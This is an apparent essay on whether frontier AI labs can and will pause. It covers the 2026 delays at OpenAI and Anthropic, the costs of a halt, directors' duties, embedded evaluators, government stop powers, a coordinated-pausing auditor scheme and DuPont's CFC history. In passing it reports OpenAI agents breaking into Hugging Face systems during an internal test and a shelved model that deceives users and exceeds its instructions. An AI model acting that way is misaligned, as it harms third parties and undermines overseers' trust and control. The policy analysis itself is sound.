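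Any company whose software had just broken into somebody else's systems would want to find out why before running more of it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it said the incident underlined their urgency. Its own chronology suggests the incident mattered more than that, at least for the two-week pause. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the incident had started a broader shift in how labs thought about scaling safely. If so, it may have changed some people's minds as well as forcing a clean-up, and the lab would deserve some credit for that.

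This explanation fits Anthropic's six-week delay much less well. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), rumours were circulating that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown. In any case, the delay had begun earlier in the month.

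**Government pressure.** While OpenAI was restricting work on Astra, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The administration was also setting up a process for reviewing models before release. A lab might well prefer a short pause of its own design to a longer one imposed by officials, especially after what happened to Fable 5 in June. Anthropic announced its pause less than a month after midterm elections in which voters showed anger at AI companies. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats.

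**Product quality and timing.** Shelving GPT-6.1, a planned release, probably cost OpenAI more than pausing research jobs for a few days. The decision is still hard to interpret, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a purely commercial company might also have shelved it. As for Anthropic's pretraining delay, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one batch of models and needed time for the later stages of training. If so, part of the delay would have happened anyway, and outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the original schedule. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, which is plausible but depends on employees knowing the schedule and being willing to talk.

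**Publicity.** In August, both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public, and looking responsible may have helped. Anthropic's November announcement fits this explanation less well, because it came 11 days after the company's shares started trading on 19 November, too late to impress buyers before the offering. But the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before, and on the day of the announcement they closed up 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading can't show why investors were buying, but it suggests they didn't see the delay as a serious loss, and a delay that a lab's owners don't see as a loss is weak evidence of sacrifice.

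Labs also have to impress their own researchers. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI's effort was genuine, but said more of its researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Anthropic had critics to placate too, including more than 100 people who protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Keeping safety researchers is good whatever the motive, but a reckless lab that needed their talent would also want to keep them.

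Any of these explanations could also be true of a sincere lab, since committed labs also have incidents, worry about regulators and want good products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took roughly this view of Amodei's claim that Anthropic had often given up revenue for its mission. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision in ways that aren't obvious.

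Amodei's most informative disclosure may have been about staffing. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A lab that only wanted publicity could have announced the six-week pretraining delay without reassigning anyone. The reassignments probably slow capabilities work for longer than the delay does, and employees would notice if the company quietly reversed them.

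Anthropic's decision in January should also be more informative than the one in November. If its security or alignment work is behind schedule and Anthropic extends the delay, it will give up time it hadn't planned to lose, and most of the rival explanations will be harder to apply. If it goes ahead on schedule, outsiders will have to take its word that the work was finished.

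## Whether a lab could afford to stop for longer

The stops of 2026 lasted days or weeks. Stopping until researchers solve a hard alignment problem could take many months, and few people will believe a lab's promise to stop that long if the lab would go bankrupt first.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". During the pause, the company would work on security and other safeguards, and customers would keep their access to existing models. No leading lab seems to make a comparable promise in its current framework. But Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it went public in November 2026, so outsiders can now make a fair guess at whether it could afford to stop.

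### Customers who can leave and bills that stay

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96bn in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56bn in the second and $1.38bn a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Much of that revenue could disappear quickly. About 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026), and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

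Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's models had slipped in practical quality compared with its rivals', and blamed this for a disappointing third quarter. Revenue still grew by 47%, so customers evidently don't all leave as soon as a competitor has something better, though a six-month halt would test their loyalty much more. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the company to have a lead of less than a month to use for a pause. If so, it could easily be five months behind by the end of a six-month halt.

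Anthropic's computing bills are much harder to escape. It has commitments of $900.9bn, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7bn falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6bn before the end of 2030. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2bn whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it.

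Missing a payment could also cause other problems. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others. Lenders might then demand early repayment, and the company might lose computing infrastructure it needs to run its existing products.

In Fearon's terms, these contracts tie Anthropic's hands by committing it to growth. The company told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A lab that promised to pause and then signed such contracts would make its promise harder to believe, even if it did not change its safety policy.

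However, Anthropic probably has around $200bn in cash. Mowshowitz put the figure at $131bn in October, and the company's November offering then raised about $81bn (980 million shares at $83 each), according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Under the terms filed two days earlier, existing shareholders were due to receive only about 3% of the proceeds.

OpenAI looks less able to afford a halt. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn for the third quarter, so the company was already spending roughly twice what it earned. If that continued for six months with flat sales, it would lose about $22bn, and more if customers left.

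### What six months might cost

Consider a lab of about Anthropic's size that stops all training of new models for six months but keeps selling the ones it has. The example rests on these assumptions:

- **Revenue** starts at $17bn a quarter. Without a halt it would grow 20% a quarter, and with one it stays flat or falls.
- **Computing** costs $35bn over the six months, which is half of what Anthropic owes for the year. The lab can't cancel or resell any of it.
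- **Everything else** costs $8bn. Anthropic's costs other than computing were about $5bn in the first half of 2026, and the example leaves room for growth.
- **Lost customers** leave on the first day and don't return during the halt.
- The lab starts with $200bn and raises no more money. Taxes and interest are ignored.

| Case | Revenue | Costs | Change in cash | Cost of the halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
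| No halt | $45bn | $43bn | +$2bn | – |
| Halt, no customers lost | $34bn | $43bn | −$9bn | $11bn |
| Halt, rivals take 10% | $30.6bn | $43bn | −$12.4bn | $14.4bn |
| Halt, rivals take 25% | $25.5bn | $43bn | −$17.5bn | $19.5bn |
| Halt, rivals take 50% | $17bn | $43bn | −$26bn | $28bn |

The last column compares each halt with the top row, so it includes sales the lab would have gained as well as money it would lose. These figures depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If revenue would otherwise have kept growing at 47% a quarter, each halt would cost about $17bn more.

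Even in the bottom row, the lab uses only 13% of its cash, so it could survive a six-month halt. The more serious danger comes afterwards, because Anthropic's computing commitments rise to an average of about $117bn a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If half the customers never returned and revenue stayed at $34bn a year, the lab would then lose about $99bn a year. Its reserve would run out roughly two and a half years after the halt began, unless it could cancel contracts or raise more money.

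But flat revenue would eventually ruin this lab even if it kept every customer. With revenue of $68bn a year, it would still lose about $65bn a year once its larger bills came due. The lab can afford a six-month halt if growth resumes afterwards, but it can't know beforehand whether growth will resume.

The example probably overstates computing costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5bn on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity it books years ahead. A lab that stopped training could use the idle chips to serve customers instead of renting more. If it would otherwise have rented on that scale for six months, it would save up to $10bn, nearly the whole cost of a halt in which no customers leave. It would save less if it also used those chips for safety research.

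### What Anthropic told investors about delays

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that safety might cost them money. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the company said its assessments of a model might lead it to delay the release, restrict access, or withhold the model from general use. Such warnings make a later delay a bit easier, because shareholders who read them will struggle to argue that the company misled them.

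But these warnings are mostly about releases, and the company was less open about stopping development. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone, apart from letting in embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the lab), and thinks it plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. That reading was somewhat too pessimistic, since Amodei disclosed the six-week pretraining delay a month later. But a delay of that length costs far less than the halts in the table.

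Mowshowitz also says that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Rijo reported that Anthropic added to the 2 November version of the filing that it might "imminently" reach its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Its policy doesn't require it to stop at that threshold, and stopping would mean giving up, at least temporarily, what it has told shareholders it needs to compete.

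### What directors may lawfully give up

A company's directors could lawfully agree to a long halt, although people sometimes assume that a duty to maximise profit would prevent it. Even in an ordinary company, directors have wide discretion to accept losses now for the sake of the business later. That makes it easy to defend stopping work on a product that might cause a disaster.

The law is more restrictive when shareholders would never get the money back. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. He argues that the offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to control the platform.

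Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to avoid this problem. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, directors satisfy their duty to balance these interests if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound business judgment could approve it.

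Anthropic's directors could therefore almost certainly approve any of the halts in the table, provided they had seriously considered the danger and the cost. A halt that seemed sure to bankrupt the company would be harder to defend, because directors must still weigh stockholders' interests. Nobody knows exactly where the limit is. The few publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller and have never faced such a choice.

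The same discretion lets directors refuse to pause. They could decide that humanity benefits more if Anthropic stays at the frontier, and a court would probably accept that too. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Public benefit status removes a legal excuse for not pausing, but it doesn't require directors to pause at any particular point.

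### Investors and staff who own shares

Public shareholders can't easily force Anthropic's directors out over a halt. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors' main power is to sell their shares or decline to buy new ones. Anthropic will probably need more capital for its computing commitments, and a low share price would make that capital more expensive to raise. Investors didn't punish the six-week delay, but that is weak evidence of how they would react to a halt with no end date.

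A lower share price would hurt the staff too. Someone with $5m in shares would lose $1.5m on paper if a halt cut the price by 30%. Many of the people who would judge whether a model was too dangerous presumably have a stake like this. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal interest in the share price. But founders who care about the causes they plan to fund would still want the shares to be worth more.

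Participants in a forum debate about conditional pauses argued that staff might give a pause much larger downsides than it appears to have. A frontier lab employs many people who are very good at making models more capable. If it stops training, some may leave for a rival or start their own company, which would speed up AI development elsewhere. Others may stay and keep finding better training methods without technically training a frontier model, leaving the lab ready to leap ahead as soon as the pause ends.

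One answer in that debate was that the lab should give these people other work. It could move more than half its capabilities researchers to safety projects and devote more than half its computing power to safety. It would need to start early, because going from, say, 2% of its effort on safety to 50% overnight would waste a lot of time. Anthropic's staff reassignments in November are a modest version of this.

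Another participant doubted that a frontier lab could make the switch at all, because its staff would have spent years in a culture of scaling and could become extremely rich if they pushed ahead. This participant thought a lab should concentrate on maintaining the pause and let many researchers move to organisations with better incentives. A third suggestion was that a lab should be willing to dismiss three-quarters of its staff and support itself by running existing models.

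I think the first answer is more realistic for a six-month halt. A lab that expects to restart has to keep most of its staff, and many researchers who joined because they worry about AI would probably welcome the chance to work on safety. The sceptic has a stronger case if the halt might last for years, since people won't wait indefinitely for shares to recover or for their old jobs to come back. Dismissing most of the staff would save money, but many would go straight to competitors unless there were restrictions on where they could work next.

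### Preparations that outsiders could check

The 2023 pledge on finances was weak because it gave outsiders nothing to measure. A lab could make several more specific preparations, and parts of some already exist.

| Preparation | What already exists | What is only a proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash reserve | Anthropic has roughly $200bn | Setting part of it aside for a halt |
| Cautious purchases of computing | Amodei says Anthropic plans around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts | Planning for a halt as well as for weak demand |
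| Flexible computing contracts | About $213.8bn of Anthropic's commitments carry termination rights or conditions not yet met | A right to defer payments during a safety halt |
| Longer customer contracts | Anthropic offers discounts for multi-year minimum spending | Agreeing with customers in advance what happens in a halt |
| A budget for a halt | Ordinary financial planning | A published estimate of what a long delay would cost |
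| Pay that doesn't depend on growth | Cash salaries | Payments that make up for losses on shares during a halt |

The figure for flexible contracts, from AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), is less reassuring than it looks. It combines contracts Anthropic could end with arrangements that haven't started because some condition is unmet. A right to leave a contract in 2029 would also be of little use in a halt next spring.

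Sharma proposes that before a lab's board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should draw up a budget for a 90-day delay, covering the computing bills that would continue, obligations to customers, and the effects on cash and pay. This would cost little, and a board that had already seen the numbers would be less likely to panic. Publishing a summary would also help outsiders, although the lab might not want competitors to know how long it could afford to pause.

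A reserve alone is weak evidence that a lab would stop, because the lab could spend the money on its next training run. Putting the reserve in escrow, as a reducible cost of the kind Quek studied, would be stronger evidence.

Deferral rights would probably help more than any other measure in the table, since computing is by far the largest expense. If the lab in the example could defer half its computing payments during the halt, it would postpone $17.5bn in spending, enough to cover its entire shortfall if rivals took a quarter of its customers. Cloud companies would want compensation, but when computing is scarce they could rent the idle capacity to others. They might well rent it to a rival lab, which would then train faster because the first lab had stopped.

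Keeping staff would cost much less than computing. Paying 1,000 key researchers and engineers $1m each to stay would cost $1bn, under 3% of the computing bill for the same six months. This might not satisfy people with tens of millions of dollars in shares, but it would make waiting easier for most of the others.

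## Outside parties who could call the halt

If a lab could pause but chose not to, an outside party would have to stop it. In the United States and Europe, no outsider has an established power to halt a frontier lab's training run. The US government might be able to do so by stretching laws written for other purposes, and the bodies that choose the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI could appoint people who would order a halt. Neither has happened. Most outsiders can only examine a lab's work and publish some of what they find.

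### Five powers

An outsider could hold any of five powers over a lab, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- **See.** The outsider can read test results and internal documents, and question staff.
- **Publish.** It can tell the public what it found, whether or not the lab likes it.
- **Delay.** It can hold up a training run or a release for a limited time, for instance until it finishes a review.
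- **Stop.** It can end the activity, with no date for resuming.
- **Refuse a restart.** It can keep the activity stopped until it is satisfied that the danger has passed.

The power to halt a lab achieves little without the power to refuse a restart. If the lab decides when the halt ends, it could declare its safeguards adequate the next day. This is why the specimen clause earlier let the assessor decide both when a halt begins and when it ends.

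It also matters which activity the outsider can stop. Most existing powers cover the release of a model. A power to block releases would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the OpenAI agents responsible were taking part in an internal test.

| Outsider | Strongest power today | What it covers | Where the power comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Publish, with some redactions | Risks, incidents and safety practices | An agreement with Anthropic |
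| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Refuse approval, in one narrow case | Decisions that rest largely on the risk from rivals' models | Anthropic's policy, which its board can amend |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Stop | Releases | Terms OpenAI agreed with two state attorneys general |
| California, and New York from 2027 | See some reports, and fine the lab afterwards | Breaches of a published framework | State law |
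| European Commission | Stop | Availability in the EU | The EU's AI Act |
| US government | Stop and, in effect, refuse a restart | Access to two models, in June 2026 | An export-control order with no stated legal basis |

### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators can see more of a lab than any other outsider. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing access close to an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other labs. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He based the idea on the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

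Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work as attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. A METR team followed in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and had begun talking to Hugging Face.

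Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can publish any objection, and Anthropic can't veto it. But Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

These terms are much better than the old ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it, although it redacted nothing.

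METR published its first findings from the deeper access on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An outsider with the power to call a halt could have acted on that doubt, but METR could only publish it, because Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The review also came out 113 days after the date it covered, so an evaluator responsible for calling a halt would have to work much faster.

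Readers couldn't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information might help other developers move faster.

Comparing this arrangement to bank supervision makes it look better than it is. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat "No", partly because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

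Gyges is right about evaluators' power to stop a model but, I think, too harsh about their power to expose a broken promise. Anthropic would look terrible if it expelled evaluators who had just caught it breaking its word, so their presence raises *p*, the chance that outsiders discover a breach. In February, however, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, so evaluators can now check only smaller promises, such as the 14-day waiting period.

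Outside access also remains largely voluntary. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Anthropic says the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but a lab can do that without agreeing to stop when an auditor tells it to.

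### The Trust and OpenAI's safety committee

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained new powers over external review in 2026, but no general power to stop a model. Since April, it has been able to demand an external review of any risk report. It can also decide that a report is redacted heavily enough to require the same review that is compulsory at the automated-research threshold.

These reviews don't delay anything. Under Anthropic's July policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before the board and the Trust receive it. Reviewers get it up to a week later and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, but it hasn't promised this.

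The Trust comes closest to a veto when Anthropic goes ahead largely because of the risk from rivals' models, since the risk report then needs the Trust's approval. But the board could delete that requirement from the policy. The Trust can also elect most of the directors. That would take longer, but a new majority could halt anything the company does, including a training run.

OpenAI's equivalent has broader formal powers. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards. OpenAI accepted these terms in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025, so it can't drop them as easily as a commitment in its Preparedness Framework.

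However, this power covers releases but not training runs, and the Foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's. The committee also doesn't seem to have used this power in 2026, since accounts of the August pauses and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 attribute both to OpenAI's management.

### When a framework becomes enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the state fine them if they don't follow it. A promise therefore becomes enforceable once it appears in the framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

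New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works similarly, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would have barred labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban.

A lab that wants to continue past its pause trigger can amend its framework first, because California law requires it to publish and justify the change but not to get anyone's approval.

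A lab can also keep the promise out of the enforceable document. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI also wrote a separate document for its legal duties.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its policy, and objects that the framework has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. His complaints are listed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei defended this approach as necessary for flexibility.

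So a lab could make a pause promise legally enforceable by writing it into its compliance framework, but the lab could also take it out again. While the promise was in force, the state could only fine the lab for breaking it. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess and disclose, but give nobody the power to interrupt a system.

### Governments that can withdraw a model

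Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from a provider, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a lab with revenue of $68bn a year, the maximum fine would be about $2bn. That would hurt, but it's much less than the $10bn a lab gains by continuing in the earlier examples. The larger limitation is that the Act doesn't generally apply to research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could cut a lab off from its European customers while the lab kept training in the United States.

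The US government has already forced a lab to withdraw its models, during the June dispute over the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, once the new filter was ready.

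For almost three weeks, the government held the two strongest powers on the scale. But it used them to control access to finished models, and its legal authority was unclear. According to Perez, it never published the order or explained the legal basis, and it disclosed no specific national-security finding. An executive order signed a week earlier did not provide that basis, because it explicitly did not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

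Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A similar order could disrupt training because a lab's foreign researchers would immediately lose access to its newest models. But its American staff could continue, so the order would be a clumsy way to stop a training run.

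The government can also simply ask a lab to halt. That summer it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI protested but complied. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements.

Some lawmakers have proposed clearer powers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from releasing an advanced AI system unless they complied with a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act followed in July 2026. As of October, Congress had not created any general power to stop AI systems.

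Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" hides the hardest questions: who may order a stop, what evidence they need, and who is responsible for a mistake. Few laws answer these questions. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified when a stopped system may resume.

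A power to order a halt would also be of little use if nobody could carry out the order. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 that remained after screening, roughly 80% involved no stop. Where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle to stopping AI agents was usually technical rather than legal. These incidents mostly concern systems already in use, so they are weaker evidence about training runs, which a lab can physically shut down as long as the model hasn't escaped.

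The labs are trying to influence what Congress does next. Anthropic's draft bill, which had leaked by October, would have overridden parts of state law. Calvin complained that it seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a lab's development or deployment of a model. Amodei replied and, according to Mowshowitz, agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

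Amodei's November outline for legislation includes audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He favours a compulsory waiting period, which would at least create a legal power to delay. It would apply whether or not anyone thought a particular model was dangerous, so nobody would first have to show that it was.

### One auditor for every lab

The most developed plan for an outsider who can call a halt is older than any of these arrangements. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from GovAI, set out a scheme with five steps:

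1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
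5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that started the pause.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run the scheme. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, all hire the same auditor, or obey a law. They thought the single auditor was close to the best compromise between what would be good for society and what labs might accept.

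In that version, the auditor would test every participant's frontier models. If any model failed, all participants would have to pause the relevant work, and none could restart without the auditor's permission. The auditor would hold all five powers on the scale, over both training and release. Whether competition law would let labs agree to this is a separate question.

Alaga and Schuett listed several weaknesses in the scheme. Labs might not trust one auditor with so much power, particularly if their main competitors stayed out. Testing for dangerous behaviour can itself be dangerous, because the tester tries to bring it out. They also noted that a lab under contract with other labs could pay the penalty instead of pausing. The same would presumably apply to a contract with an auditor.

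Part of the design now exists. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals could do the auditor's job. ARC Evals later became METR, and in early 2026 METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, and METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with the companies had shaped the process. The terms included a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company leave without a public announcement. None of the arrangements above includes the 2023 design's central feature, that one failed test stops every lab.

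### Should anyone have this power?

People who distrust the current evaluators have good reason to worry about giving them more power. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, and Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

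These ties make an evaluator less likely to call a needed halt. But they are a poor reason to leave the decision with the lab, which depends on its own revenue far more than METR does. Changing who pays evaluators would help more. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Errors are harder to deal with. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor with a veto would therefore have to rely on much the same uncertain judgment that labs use now, though the auditor would have no product to ship.

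Suppose, as an invented example, that under the single-auditor scheme five labs each submit four safe models a year, and the auditor's test wrongly fails 2% of safe models. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 33%, and each false alarm could stop all five labs. If a second, independent test had to agree before anybody stopped, the chance would fall below 1%. But if each test catches 70% of dangerous models, requiring both to agree would catch only 49%.

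The most serious objection to giving a government the power to call a halt is that officials could use a safety law to punish a company they dislike or to favour its competitor. Anthropic clashed with the Department of War in the year before the leaked-bill dispute, and the June order came from the same administration. That doesn't show that the order was retaliation, but the government did not disclose its reasons, so outsiders had no good way to rule retaliation out.

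Secrecy causes the same problem for private auditors. If METR halted a training run because of evidence that Anthropic had required it to redact, the public couldn't tell whether the halt was justified. Some of that evidence may be too dangerous or commercially valuable to publish, but a judge or a second evaluator could still examine it in private.

All these objections are weaker against a short halt than against a permanent veto. A law could let an approved auditor stop a training run for 14 days after one failed test. A longer halt would require a second team to confirm the result and a regulator to give reasons that the lab could challenge in court. In the example above, the first test would still stop 70% of dangerous models for two weeks, and most false alarms would delay a lab by no more than that.

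## Companies that gave up profitable technologies

Almost no outsider can force a frontier lab to stop, so it matters whether companies ever give up profitable technologies by choice. Some have. DuPont stopped making the chemicals that were depleting the ozone layer, CVS stopped selling cigarettes, and Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition software. But each gave up a small part of its business, and most such companies have acted only after months or years of outside pressure.

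### DuPont's thirteen-year promise

DuPont's case is the closest in form to a pause commitment, because the company said in advance that it would stop production if scientists confirmed a danger. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and break down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont responded with a newspaper advertisement on 30 June 1975. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace paper, the company wrote that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard.

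The promise didn't define reputable evidence or name anyone to judge it, so DuPont judged it. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield that protects* (Linden, 1993) reported that the company set a tough standard and challenged Rowland at every turn. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont tried to persuade Congress and regulators that they could safely wait two or three years for better science. DuPont didn't decide to stop until nearly 13 years after the advertisement.

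Customers moved much faster. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its aerosols, and other large consumer companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978. When regulators proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a lobby group that brought producers together with the many small businesses that used CFCs. Once Ronald Reagan became president and the threat of regulation faded, it all but halted its research into substitutes. (Linden put its spending on that research in the late 1970s at $15m, while Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, put it at about $70m.)

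DuPont also supplied some of the evidence on whether it should stop making CFCs, and it had better information than almost anyone about how much the world was likely to use. In 1983, a section of a National Academy of Sciences report suggested that ozone loss might be fairly mild if production stayed flat. DuPont's representatives told one meeting after another that the market was "mature", but output grew by roughly 7% a year. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had believed them, later accused the industry of "stating lies". DuPont officials insisted that they hadn't known until 1986 that the market would grow.

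DuPont had a reasonable argument for waiting, at least at first. In a 1986 position statement, it explained that the theory predicted only gradual ozone depletion, so there had seemed to be time to do the research "without harm to health or to the environment". But in 1985, British scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where ozone had fallen much further and faster than anyone had predicted.

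### Twenty days in March 1988

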